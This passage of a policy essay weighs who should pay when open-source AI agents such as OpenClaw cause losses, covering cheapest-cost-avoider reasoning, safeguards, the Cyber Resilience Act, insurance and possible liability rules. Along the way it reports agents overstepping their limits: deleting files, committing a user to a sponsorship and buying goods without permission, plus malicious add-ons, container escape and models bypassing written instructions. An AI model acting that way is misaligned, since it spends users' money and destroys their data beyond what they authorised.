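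Open-source licences make it harder over time for hobbyists to argue that the feature costs too much. Once a large project has published it, others can copy it for much less than €80,000. A developer who forks the code and removes the feature would find that argument even harder to make.

### When the user is better placed

One of the 200,000 users keeps a database worth €500,000 on the same machine. Her expected loss is €2,500 a year, and she can buy a backup service for €200. Even with the developer's feature, her expected loss would be €750, so the backup would still be worth buying. The developer cannot know this, because her download looks the same as everyone else's. If the law made the developer cover her whole loss regardless of what she did, she would have less reason to buy the backup.

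The same service would be a waste of money for the average user, whose expected loss is €4. If it prevents the whole loss, it is worth buying when the data is worth more than €40,000, or about €133,000 if the agent already has the confirmation feature. At the same 0.5% risk, the freelancer in the deletion case faces an expected loss of €52.50 a year. He would not be careless if he declined to buy a €200 service just to guard against the agent. But a backup also protects against disk failure and laptop theft, and an external drive that costs €60 and lasts five years works out at €12 a year plus a little of his time.

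The user knows L, the value of what they could lose, while the developer has a better idea of P, how often the agent fails. Neither can apply Hand's formula properly without the other's information. A developer can cheaply narrow this information gap by publishing known failures and having the agent ask, before its first task, whether the user has a backup.

### Who can take which precaution

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority applied its guidance on agents to OpenClaw in May 2026. Its case study, *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), makes 27 recommendations to the people and firms that run the agent. Following them all would take a user four and a half hours at ten minutes each, worth €135 at the example's hourly rate. The recommendations also guard against stolen data and other harms, so they are worth more than the €4 deletion risk in the example. Even so, it would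 be far cheaper for the developer or an integrator to do some of this work once for everybody.

| Precaution | Who can take it most cheaply | What others must still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow default permissions | Developer, or integrator for its own version | User widens access when a task requires it | Many useful tasks need broad access |
| Approval and undo for irreversible actions | Developer | User reads the request | Users may approve without reading, and some actions have no undo |
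| Sandboxing (running the agent in a closed-off environment) | Developer or integrator | User decides which files to let in | Does not protect online accounts the agent can use |
| Spending caps | Bank or card issuer, or developer | User sets the amount | A cap on payments does not stop the agent from making promises |
| Add-on vetting | Whoever runs the directory | User installs only what is needed | An author can change an add-on after the check |
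| Backups | User | Developer prompts the user to make one | No help with payments or leaked data |
| Model training | Model provider | Developer recommends suitable models | The provider does not know the user's limits |

#### Defaults and sandboxing

IMDA describes OpenClaw's configuration as permissive by default. The agent has the same access as the account that installed it and can read files anywhere on the computer unless the user turns on sandboxing. Suppose there are 200,000 users, one in ten needs broad access, and changing the setting takes ten minutes of a user's time, worth €5. If sandboxing is on by default, the 20,000 who need broad access have to switch it off, at a total cost of €100,000. If it is off by default, the other 180,000 have to switch it on, at a total cost of €900,000, and many of them won't know they should.

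A safer default would still let users choose more access, which matters because access to local files is one of the main reasons people like OpenClaw. IMDA accepts this trade-off between usefulness and risk but wants users to take the risk deliberately, not because they overlooked a default.

IMDA warns that an agent may escape from a basic container, a common type of sandbox that shares parts of the host computer's system. It recommends extra controls on network traffic, and a kill switch and logs that the agent cannot alter. None of these measures would have saved Yue's emails, because her agent had legitimate access to the account. IMDA also found that OpenClaw by default stores its logs in a folder that the computer clears at every restart. The developer could fix this once, while an ordinary user would probably not notice the problem until he needed the logs.

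#### Approvals and spending caps

IMDA recommends testing that approval steps work, for example by telling the agent to "clean up the folder" and checking that it stops, shows a preview and waits. A developer can run that test before each release. It makes little sense for 200,000 users to repeat it, unless their settings differ from those the developer tested.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes an incident that resembles the purchase case. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He said he could not pay, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. He needed an approval step for messages that accept an offer. A card limit would not have prevented this, because the agent committed him to a payment without making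 one.

Yao proposes that developers' duty of care include making the agent check its actions against the user's constraints and keep a usable log. In the purchase case, the developer could supply a budget field that the harness enforces, but only the user knows that the budget is €420. Without that field, a card with a €500 limit gives much the same protection. If the field exists and the user leaves it empty, the user could have prevented the loss more cheaply than the developer.

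#### Add-ons and updates

IMDA cites scans by the security company Koi that found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub on 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February. Some posed as video downloaders or cryptocurrency trackers and installed software that steals data from Apple computers. IMDA advises users to choose skills with inspectable code and a known publisher, and to check what access each one requests. If each of 10,000 people who install a skill spends half an hour checking it, their time is worth €150,000. One reviewer at the directory could do the same check for €15, or a few hundred euros if it takes an expert a day.

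The case for leaving updates to the user is similarly weak. By late April 2026, OpenClaw had more than 400 recorded vulnerabilities, over 100 of them rated high and over 10 critical. The project had released more than 100 updates since November, and a user who spent five minutes installing each one would have spent over eight hours in total. Automatic security updates would take much less of users' time, although a faulty update would then reach everyone at once.

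#### How well the safeguards work

IMDA draws on security reports and the experience of companies such as Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. It gives no before-and-after loss figures for any safeguard, so its guidance can't be used to confirm the 70% and 80% figures in the worked example. It prefers system-enforced limits to written instructions, which it warns a model may bypass or "forget". None of its recommendations involves training the model, which the users it advises generally cannot do. Training could make a model more likely, in every harness that uses it, to ask before deleting something, but it can't provide information about which files have no backup.

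In *AI Agents & Liability*, Pan, Swaroop and colleagues argue that existing research on AI systems can help courts identify foreseeable harms and reasonable steps for developers to take. This seems right for familiar failures such as lost or planted instructions. To decide whether a safeguard was worth its cost, a court would also need to know how much harm the safeguard prevents. For most safeguards, the court will have to rely on expert estimates.

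### The American strategy on open-source components

The Biden White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) came close to adopting Calabresi's principle. It placed responsibility on those "most capable of taking action to prevent bad outcomes", and not on end-users or "the open-source developer of a component that is integrated into a commercial product". It also criticised companies for shipping insecure default settings and proposed a law to stop software publishers with market power from disclaiming all liability. The law would have given companies that followed good development practices a safe harbour from liability. Congress did not pass such a law.

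On 6 March 2026 the Trump administration issued a successor, *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (White House, 2026), in which it promises to streamline regulation, reduce compliance burdens and "address liability". The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes the strategy as a high-level document without legal or operational details. "Address liability" could mean more liability for careless software companies or less, but it probably means less, because the phrase appears in a sentence about easing burdens on business.

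Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, supports that reading. Its *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) calls the section on regulation one of the clearest departures from the 2023 strategy, and notes that the administration had already dropped stricter security requirements for the government's software suppliers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) reported that the administration had apparently not released the promised action plan alongside the strategy. A developer can therefore still use the reasoning in the 2023 passage, but can no longer present it as current federal policy.

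Even under the 2023 wording, a complete agent is not always a component. OpenClaw is a component inside Nvidia's NemoClaw or Microsoft's Scout, because those companies choose the settings and can test the whole package. When a user downloads OpenClaw from the foundation, no company has built it into a commercial product. Component makers were protected because someone further along the chain could do more to prevent the harm, and that reason is weaker when the developer's defaults reach the user unchanged. The developer could still argue that the harness is an unfinished part, because the user has to add a model.

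The strategy would not necessarily have made the foundation liable, because it was aimed at companies, especially publishers with market power. For an agent that a non-profit gives directly to a user, the strategy protected the user but did not clearly make anyone else liable instead.

### Taking care and paying for what remains

Identifying the cheapest cost avoider shows who should take a precaution, but not who should pay for the losses that happen anyway. In the worked example, 300 deletions a year still occur with the confirmation feature, causing €240,000 in losses. If every victim could sue the developer and collect in full, which is unrealistic, the developer would pay that whole amount.

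| Rule | Developer pays without the feature | Developer pays with the feature | Victims bear with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | €800,000 | €0 | €240,000 |
| Strict liability | €800,000 | €240,000 | €0 |

Under either rule, a developer who can pay will spend €80,000 on the feature, because it saves at least €560,000 in compensation. Prevention alone therefore gives little reason here to prefer strict liability. Shavell's activity argument could still favour it for a company that charges for its agent, since the price would rise with the compensation and people would use the agent less. A free agent has no price to raise, so strict liability would not reduce its use in this way.

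Strict liability could even lead to a worse design, because the developer would pay for deletions but not for the time users spend on prompts. Suppose asking about everything averted 75% of losses instead of 70%. The developer would save another €40,000 in compensation, but users would lose about €5.9 million worth of time. A company that annoyed its customers this much would lose sales, but a volunteer might lose only non-paying users. Under negligence, a court could consider the users' time when deciding whether the shorter prompts were enough.

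Liability is also only one way to get the safeguard built. A donor could fund it, an integrator could contribute the code, or a directory's operators could refuse add-ons that bypass it. These routes suit a developer who should act but could not pay €800,000.

Calabresi and Melamed treat the distribution of losses as a ground for choosing a rule, separate from efficiency. Shavell leaves it out of his model, along with people's dislike of risk and the cost of running the courts. Those omissions matter for the remaining €240,000. Spread over all 200,000 users, it would cost each €1.20 a year. Without insurance or a common fund, it falls on 300 people, who lose an average of €800 each even if they and the developer took every precaution that was worth its cost.

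## What liability would do to free software

In the worked example, €240,000 of losses remain even with the confirmation feature. A volunteer who had to pay for them could not recover the money by raising his price, because he charges nothing. He might stop publishing the agent instead, and users would then avoid its risks but also lose its benefits. This is the main objection to holding open-source developers liable. The economic reasoning is sound, but there is little evidence of how many developers would stop.

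### Why a small risk could be enough

Suppose the agent saves each of its 200,000 users €50 worth of time a year, or €10 million in total, and its developer receives €6,000 a year in donations. The agent still harms 300 people a year, who lose an average of €800 each. If only one in twenty of them sued and recovered that amount, the developer would owe €12,000, twice his donations. Shutting the project down would prevent €240,000 in harm a year, but users would lose €10 million worth of time. A company that charged each user €10 a year would collect €2 million and could pay every victim in full.

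The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source, describes the same gap between benefit and reward in *The Cyber Resilience Act introduces uncertainty and risk*. In its example, Alice makes money in Europe with code that Bob in Nebraska wrote. Bob may get none of that money, so the size of the European market gives him no reason to accept European legal risks.

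Strict liability makes this problem worse because the developer pays for the harm and gets no credit for benefits that go to others. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence for AI partly because it is more sensitive to those benefits. Under negligence, a court can decide that releasing a useful but imperfect program was reasonable. But a volunteer cannot be sure of winning, and in American courts even the winner usually pays its own lawyers, so defending against a failed claim could cost more than the project ever earned.

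Developers get rewards other than money, such as enjoyment and reputation. Steinberger had a job at OpenAI within weeks of OpenClaw's success. Someone hoping for a similar outcome may accept considerable risk, but a person who fixes bugs in an obscure component has much less to gain and would probably quit sooner. German law already holds volunteers liable for gross negligence, whatever their licence says, and Germans still publish plenty of free software. Developers therefore seem willing to tolerate liability that is limited and rarely imposed, but they might not tolerate frequent lawsuits.

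### What free software is worth

The best-known estimate comes from Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou of Harvard Business School, whose research the Linux Foundation sponsored. According to The Decoder, they combined data on open-source code inside companies' products with data on code that runs on companies' websites, then estimated what programmers would charge to write that code again.

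| Estimate | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| $4.15 billion | Rewriting the most widely used packages once | Uses lines of code as a proxy for value and ignores maintenance |
| $8.8 trillion | Every company rewriting each package it uses | Companies would buy software instead |
| $177 million | One firm rewriting each package and selling it | Less than the cost of a single rewrite |
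| €65–95 billion | Contribution to EU economic output from about €1 billion invested in 2018 | Hard to separate from other causes of growth |

Campaigners are most likely to quote the $8.8 trillion figure, but it is the least useful here. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, objects that if free software disappeared, other firms would sell replacements, so thousands of companies would not each write their own. He considers the method behind the $177 million figure in the study's appendix more realistic. But a firm could hardly stay in business selling software for less than it cost to write, so that figure is probably far too low.

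The European estimate appears in *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding* (2024), which warns that data is limited and that growth is hard to attribute to open source. OpenForum Europe, which helped write the underlying study, also predicts that 10% more open-source contributions would raise the EU's output by €100 billion. This is more useful to a legislator, because liability would reduce contributions rather than abolish free software. But a 10% fall in contributions may not lower output by the same amount, and nobody has shown that liability would cause such a fall. All these estimates use data from 2020 or earlier, before open-source agents became popular.

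### How many maintainers are unpaid

The company Tidelift pays maintainers (the people who look after open-source projects) to meet security standards. Its *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* draws on more than 400 survey responses from mid-2024. In its 2023 survey, 60% of maintainers considered themselves unpaid hobbyists, and only 13% earned most or all of their income from maintenance.

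These surveys are good evidence that unpaid work is common, but the exact share is uncertain. Tidelift benefits from publicity about unpaid maintainers, and the respondents may not be typical. In the 2021 survey, 27% of respondents were Tidelift partners, and excluding them raised the unpaid share to 57%. The surveys also don't weight responses by how widely each maintainer's software is used, so a maintainer with 50 users counts as much as one with 50 million.

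Losing a single maintainer could still do considerable damage. Ferreira (2026) reports in *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* that almost half of critical open-source projects depend on one or two people who earn little for the work.

### The campaign over the Cyber Resilience Act

The largest public test of the deterrence argument began in 2022, when the European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). The CRA does not compensate victims, but developers feared it for much the same reason they fear liability. The proposal exempted non-commercial free software, but it suggested that even charging for technical support could make a project commercial.

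Open-source organisations predicted that some developers would stop distributing their software in Europe. In *The EU's Proposed Cyber Resilience Act Will Damage the Open Source Ecosystem* (2022), the Internet Society wrote that some might adopt licences that prohibited distribution there. The Open Source Initiative expected some to withdraw their code and others to block downloads from European internet addresses. Critics quoted in ITPro's *EU Cyber Resilience Act a 'death knell' for open source software* warned that contributors would leave projects.

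Companies had their own reasons to oppose the proposal. The French free-software association April reports in *Cyber Resilience Act* that the signatories of an open letter against it included the CNLL, a French association of open-source businesses. It put the European sector's direct revenues at €30 billion. Lasota reports in *The CRA and the Challenges of Regulating Cybersecurity in Open Environments* that consumer and civil-society groups worried about corporate demands to remove liability altogether.

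The Open Source Initiative (OSI) warns in *Diverse Open Source uses highlight need for precision in Cyber Resilience Act* that excluding all open-source software would create "a significant loophole for openwashing", in which companies use an open-source label to gain advantages they have not earned. For example, a company could publish its agent's code under the MIT licence, earn its money from the service around it and claim the same protection as a hobbyist. The OSI wanted lawmakers to leave open development alone and make only direct commercial beneficiaries responsible. This is a strong argument against letting the licence alone decide who is liable, because it comes from the developers' own side.

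The campaign largely succeeded. Lasota counts 57 mentions of free and open-source software in the final text, while the proposal dealt with it in a single recital. Lawmakers exempted software that its makers do not monetise and created the category of stewards, who face no fines. In June 2025, Alden's *Open source and the Cyber Resilience Act* described the requirements for open-source projects as generally minimal.

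The predictions remain untested because the version of the law that prompted them never took effect. The campaign shows that many developers feared liability, but it doesn't show how they would have responded to it.

### Whether projects left Europe

The clearest known withdrawal is by Gnoppix, a small privacy-focused version of the Linux operating system. *EU Digital Laws Spark FOSS Liability Fears* (Rendek, 2026) reports that Gnoppix announced in late 2025 that it had moved its servers out of the EU and would block European users and refuse European donations. Gnoppix does not mention the CRA and gives several reasons, including the AI Act and a proposal to scan private messages, but it calls the EU's software liability rules "an absolute non-starter".

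Gnoppix is a poor example of a deterred volunteer, however. It sold VPN subscriptions and access to AI models, and its founder told users that it no longer counted as a non-commercial hobby project. Notebookcheck's *Privacy-focused, AI-infused Gnoppix Linux 26.6 now available* mentions a paid edition at $2.50 a month. Gnoppix would probably have been liable as a small business under the Product Liability Directive. It also kept releasing software after Europeans lost access.

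Some fears of liability seem to come from misunderstanding the law. Gnoppix believes current law requires it to block Europeans, but the directive contains no such duty. Even careful readers can overestimate the risk. Rendek rates a foundation with paid staff as likely to be commercial, although the directive presumes that non-profits supplying free software are not. A developer who cannot afford a lawyer may withdraw software because of such a rating. Clearer rules could prevent some of these withdrawals with little loss of protection for victims.

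Most developers may not yet know enough about the CRA to react to it. Muncaster (2026), in *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act*, reports an Open Source Security Foundation warning that 66% of open-source practitioners were unaware of the CRA's deadline and unready for it. People who have not heard of a law will not stop publishing or take more care because of it, so the small number of known withdrawals is weak evidence that liability is harmless.

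### Developers who cannot pay

A defendant is judgment-proof if he does not have the money to pay what a court orders. This limits what liability can achieve, since nobody can lose more than he has. In the worked example, a company that had to pay for deletions would spend €80,000 on the confirmation feature. A volunteer with €20,000 in savings would not, because even bankruptcy would cost him less than the feature. If he kept publishing and all the year's victims sued, they would share €20,000 for losses of €800,000, or 2.5 cents per euro lost.

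Liability could also change who publishes agents. A programmer who owns a house has far more reason to stop than a student with no assets. Liability might therefore drive out experienced developers and leave victims with defendants who can't pay. This is conjecture, but it follows from the same reasoning as the prediction that volunteers would stop.

Courts cannot reach some developers, such as contributors who use false names or live in countries that do not enforce foreign judgments. The people named on a project's website would then be the easiest to sue, which would give them a reason to become anonymous too. A company could also shield its assets by publishing an agent through a subsidiary that owns almost nothing.

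Suing the user may be no better. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Insuring emerging risks from AI* that people who misuse AI may themselves be unable to pay damages, which raises the question of whether developers should pay. They recommend compulsory insurance for certain AI applications.

### Whether insurance can fill the gap

Insurance would let a developer replace a small chance of financial ruin with a predictable premium, and it would give victims somebody who can pay their claims. Weil and colleagues add that insurers can charge less to developers who meet safety standards, as car insurers do for careful drivers.

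Ordinary policies cover few of the losses in the three invented cases. American general liability insurance pays mainly for injury and damage to tangible property, which under the standard wording excludes electronic data. It therefore does not cover the overpriced ticket, the deleted files or the lost bookings. Insurers have also begun to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals.

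A business that builds agents has better insurance options. Errors and omissions insurance covers customers' financial losses from faulty work, and cyber insurance covers many data breaches, unless the policy excludes AI. Armilla began selling specialist AI liability policies backed by Lloyd's of London underwriters in 2025, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company insures agents that meet its own standard.

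Insurers find agents hard to price, according to Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, because the same agent can behave differently in the same situation and the records of what it did are often sparse. Many losses may also occur at once. Weil and colleagues warn that a single model's failure could harm many applications, and a shared harness or plug-in directory creates the same risk. Li reports that malicious skills on ClawHub compromised more than 9,000 OpenClaw installations. If each compromise had cost the user €800, that episode would have produced €7.2 million in claims.

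A foundation with staff and accounts can apply for errors and omissions insurance and for cover that protects its directors. It may struggle to get a good price, because it cannot tell an insurer how many people use the agent or what they use it for. Volunteers have worse prospects, because household liability policies generally do not cover pure economic loss and insurers usually base professional premiums on turnover, which volunteers do not have. Without the confirmation feature, even a hobbyist with 500 users faces expected losses of €2,000 a year, and a premium would also have to cover the insurer's own costs. A law requiring insurance that volunteers could not buy would in effect forbid them to publish.

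### Popular agents and commercial suppliers

Arguments about unpaid hobbyists do not apply well to OpenClaw, whose foundation has ten employees and corporate donors. Unlike hobbyists, some of those donors, such as OpenAI, can profit from the agent's popularity. If the foundation became liable, donors could pay for insurance or testing, or they could stop donating. There is no evidence yet of which they would choose.

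Exempting free software can also give less safe products an advantage. Suppose a company adds the confirmation feature and compensates the remaining victims. It has to add the cost, €1.60 per user in the first year, to its price. An exempt rival without the feature charges nothing but leaves each user with an expected loss of €4. Users who knew this would pay the extra €1.60, but most can't compare the risks and may choose the free agent, though nobody appears to have measured how many do. The company may also be building on free code, which saves it far more than €1.60 per user.

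Making only commercial suppliers liable would avoid most of the direct deterrence, but it might still affect volunteers. Gooding (2025) reports in *Open Source Maintainers Feeling the Weight of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act* that a Fortune 500 company sent Daniel Stenberg, who created the widely used download tool cURL, a formal request for security information about an old version of cURL's library. Stenberg maintains the library as a volunteer and had no relationship with the company. He could ignore the request, unlike a lawsuit, but answering many of them would take time away from fixing bugs. Companies could pay maintainers for this work, though in September 2026 Fermigier still listed who pays maintainers as an unresolved question.

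Developers who earn a little from their software are the most likely to change their behaviour. Someone who charges €5 a month may stop charging to keep the exemption, which would leave the project with less money for testing and security. Gnoppix's refusal of European donations suggests that this could happen, but one project does not show how common it would be.

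## Choosing a liability rule

A legislature that wants to change who pays for an agent's mistakes can choose from six broad rules. It can grant immunity for published code, rely on negligence, make commercial suppliers strictly liable, make whoever runs the agent strictly liable, tie liability to control over the software, or compensate victims through a fund or compulsory insurance. Most current proposals concern large AI companies and must be adapted somewhat to fit free software.

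### Immunity for published code

Under this rule, nobody would owe damages for publishing an agent's source code. Developers would know without hiring a lawyer that they weren't liable for publishing, and courts wouldn't have to decide what counts as commercial activity. Supporters can also make a free speech argument based on *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a US federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court also recognised that the government may have an interest in regulating what code does, and harm such as a wiped disk comes from running the agent rather than from the ideas in its code.

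Immunity would protect a developer who ignored a bug report as fully as one who never received it. It would also give companies a reason to publish code just to escape liability. The US government has distanced itself from shielding AI companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told them, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*).

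A narrower immunity would apply only to claims by people who chose to use the agent. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes this as a way to respect freedom of contract while protecting bystanders. This immunity would bar the users' claims for €14,280 in the purchase and deletion cases, but not the small company's claim for €6,000. A valid warranty disclaimer already has much the same effect, but a statute would end disputes over whether the user accepted the licence.

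### Negligence with a safe harbour

Under a negligence rule, a court can expect more from a foundation with staff than from a hobbyist, but developers cannot know in advance what a court will consider reasonable. A safe harbour reduces this uncertainty by protecting developers who adopt safeguards listed in the law.

Haykel examines two American bills from 2025. Under California's SB 813, private organisations chartered by the state's attorney general would certify developers, who would then have a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The federal RISE Act would shift liability for errors from developers to the licensed professionals who use their AI, provided the developers published detailed documentation. If the freelancer in the deletion case were a licensed engineer, he might have to bear the whole €10,500.

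Haykel warns that certifiers who depend on developers for income may compete by being lenient, and that their methods may become obsolete within months. Safeguards can also fail. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of the reporter Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs without his permission, although OpenAI had designed it to ask before making a purchase. This real incident resembles the purchase case, but the amount was small and Operator was a closed commercial product.

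Few volunteers could afford an audit, so a list of features would suit them better. Yao wants agents to check constraints, keep a usable log, flag uncertain information and confirm important steps during the task. If the harness could enforce a budget but the user left it blank, the developer would not be liable and the user would bear the €3,780. However, the list could go out of date, and developers might do nothing beyond it.

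American negligence law can also reduce or deny compensation to victims who share the blame. According to Haykel, four states and the District of Columbia bar a claim if the victim was even 1% at fault, and 33 states bar it once the victim's share reaches 50% or 51%. A freelancer who was 40% at fault for the deletion would recover €6,300 in most states but nothing in Alabama. At 55%, he would recover €4,725 in the 12 states that only reduce the award, and nothing in the 33 states with a 50% or 51% limit.

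### The AI Liability Directive and the debate over reviving it

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims easier to prove. The directive would have let courts order the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence, and presume that a defendant who refused had breached a duty of care. Once the claimant had established a breach, the court could also have presumed that the breach led to the AI system's harmful output. The claimant would still have had to prove that this output caused the damage, and national law would still have decided which losses a victim could recover.

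Agents that book flights or tidy disks would rarely count as high-risk, so the disclosure rule would rarely have applied to them. For these agents, the court could presume a causal link only if it also found that the link was excessively difficult to prove. In the stranger case, the company might have benefited from that presumption after proving that the developer was careless, but in Germany it would still have recovered nothing for its lost bookings.

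In his 2025 study for the European Parliament, Bertolini argues that keeping the proposed directive unchanged would be even worse than withdrawing it. He expects national courts to fall back on familiar rules instead of using its complicated presumptions, and fears that a weak directive would block a better one. Parliament's research service had also recommended something stronger in September 2024, as Agence Europe reports in *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*.

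The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, and members of Parliament argued about it again on 22 October 2026. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed national governments for their "big reluctance" and noted that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, has pointed out that its fines punish companies without compensating victims.

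The centre-right was divided on liability. Arba Kokalari of Sweden accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet", but Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed an international inspection regime that would include liability requirements.

According to Stanciuc, the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants a new liability act that covers the testing and development of AI. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) also links the renewed debate to incidents before commercial deployment. Van Sparrentak's act would matter for events like the Hugging Face breach, but it would add little for someone harmed by an agent already available to download, unless it also let victims recover more kinds of losses. Reviving the 2022 text would do even less for the victims in the three cases.

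### Strict liability for commercial suppliers

A company that sells an agent can test it, insure it and include the cost of accidents in the price. The EU directive already makes commercial suppliers strictly liable and exempts volunteers. A legislature could extend that liability to cover lost money and work files.

During the negotiations on that directive, Parliament proposed an additional exemption for small software firms. According to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*, the exemption would have applied only if another business was liable for the damage. The final directive instead lets business customers agree not to seek reimbursement from their small suppliers.

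Exempting small firms only when the victim could sue another business was a better idea than exempting them all. A five-person company supplying a component to a large integrator would have been exempt because the victim could sue the integrator, but it would have remained liable if it had sold an agent directly to the freelancer. An integrator could have abused the rule by selling through a subsidiary with no assets, so the exemption would also have needed to require that the other business could pay.

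Coverage under Sam Altman's proposed framework depends on what a model can do. Stanciuc reports that it would cover companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. That threshold suits the danger of hacking, but a much weaker model can overspend on a flight or delete a folder. The framework would probably not cover someone who writes only a harness, because they supply no model.

In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' markets. For agents, these effects could be connected, because a model provider that had to pay for accidents in other people's harnesses would have a reason to allow only its own agent to use the model.

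The rule's main gap is that people harmed by an agent that a user downloaded for free may have no commercial supplier to sue. It is also uncertain how much the rule would improve safety. Bertolini found no evidence that the EU's 1985 product liability law led manufacturers to invest more in safety, and thinks safety regulation and reputation matter more. But he also found that few victims sued, so the 1985 law was a poor test of what strict liability can achieve.

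### Strict liability for whoever runs the agent

Kahn's example of strict liability is the owner of a tiger, who must pay if it hurts someone. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) would put advanced AI in a legal category that traditionally includes blasting with explosives. He was responding to OpenAI's hacks, in which one company had both built and run the agents. For an open-source agent, these comparisons suggest that the user would be liable, because the person who keeps the tiger or sets off the explosives pays, not the breeder or the manufacturer.

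The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* applies this idea to private individuals. Anyone who ran the open model DeepSeek at home would be liable for its actions as if they were his own. The post proposes criminal as well as civil liability, although its author accepts in the comments that individuals deserve more lenient treatment.

The post makes whoever deploys the *model* liable, which leads to odd results for agents. Anthropic would apparently be liable if an OpenClaw user connected to its hosted Claude, but the user would be liable if he ran DeepSeek on his own computer. A flaw in the harness could therefore make a different party liable depending on which model the user chose, but never the people who wrote the harness.

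A legislature could avoid this by naming the person who gives the agent its tasks as the liable party. That would help the small company in the stranger case, because it would only have to prove whose agent had disrupted its system. It would not help in the purchase and deletion cases, where the user is the victim. Commenters on the post also expect cautious individuals to run agents through companies with limited liability. A stranger could then win a judgment against a company that has no assets to pay it.

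Compulsory insurance would solve that problem, as it does for cars, but agents have no number plates, and a website's owner often cannot tell who is running one. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) suggests agent IDs and mandatory logs. In the United States, Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, which would give strangers harmed by an agent two possible defendants.

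### Liability that follows control

British law already reduces the responsibility of people in self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates accident victims and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself.

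Interface applies the same principle to AI agents and divides them into five levels. At levels one and two, the user closely supervises narrow tasks and remains mainly liable. At levels three and four, responsibility begins to move to developers and integrators. At level five, the agent decides and acts with minimal human involvement, and developers and providers bear more of the liability.

OpenClaw's level depends on its settings. If the user must approve each action, it is near the bottom of the scale, but with its default settings and half-hourly checklist it is much higher. A court would therefore have to ask who chose the settings. Interface also groups everyone who builds an agent under "developer", which leaves open how to divide liability between the harness developer and the model developer. Self-driving cars are easier to regulate because the government authorises them, a named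 company is responsible for how they drive, and they must be insured.

Under the 2018 Act, an insurer may refuse to compensate an insured person who failed to install an update he should have known was critical to safety, but it must still compensate other victims. A similar rule would suit agents well. The law could reject a user's own claim if he had ignored the fix for a flaw like ClawJacked, while leaving other people's claims unaffected.

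For an open-source agent, control means choosing the defaults, issuing updates and deciding what the official download contains. Under a control-based rule, whoever made these choices would be liable for the resulting harm, whether or not they earned money. OpenClaw's foundation would be liable for harm from a default that deletes files without asking, Nvidia for harm from NemoClaw's settings, and a user for harm from switching off an approval step.

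Bertolini made a similar argument in a 2020 study for Parliament, proposing strict liability for the party best able to control and manage a risk. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, hosts, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. A court could use these security duties to decide who should have acted, though they are not rules on compensation.

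This rule covers free downloads, so a company cannot escape liability by giving its code away. But it also covers volunteers, who control their agents' defaults as fully as Nvidia controls NemoClaw's. Without a threshold, a programmer could lose his house over harm caused by a weekend project that became popular.

### Where to set the threshold

The control-based rule could apply from 50,000 installations, somewhat above the point at which the confirmation feature in the worked example pays for itself. But installations are hard to count. A developer could remove the version check that counts them, or split an agent into ten packages with 10,000 users each. A rival could push a hobbyist over the threshold with automated downloads. The law could count distinct downloads from official sources and treat packages under common control as one project, but this would still miss copies on other sites.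 Projects can also grow suddenly, as OpenClaw did when it gained 100,000 stars in a week. Delaying the rule for six months after a project crosses the threshold would give its author time to add safeguards, find a foundation or stop.

Revenue is easier to check and identifies people who can pay. But a company could keep the agent in a non-profit with no income and earn its money from hosting through a sister company. It could also pay a programmer's salary directly, which would keep the payment out of the project's accounts. The law could count donated labour and the income of linked companies, but then projects that have never kept accounts would need detailed ones. Revenue is also a poor measure of danger, because a free agent with a million users can do more harm than a paid one with 200.

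Under a threshold based on notice, anyone who distributed an agent would be liable if a flaw caused a loss more than, say, 14 days after he received a report of it, unless he had fixed the flaw, posted a prominent warning or withdrawn the download. The volunteer who ignored a bug report for three months would be liable. A developer could try to avoid notice by closing his bug tracker, so the law should treat a report as received if it appears in a public vulnerability database and the project lists no contact address.

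False reports are the opposite danger, since AI makes it easy to send thousands of plausible ones. A valid notice should therefore include a test that reproduces the flaw. Even then, notices could create a lot of work, since OpenClaw has more than 400 recorded vulnerabilities. A page listing hundreds of dangers also wouldn't warn users effectively.

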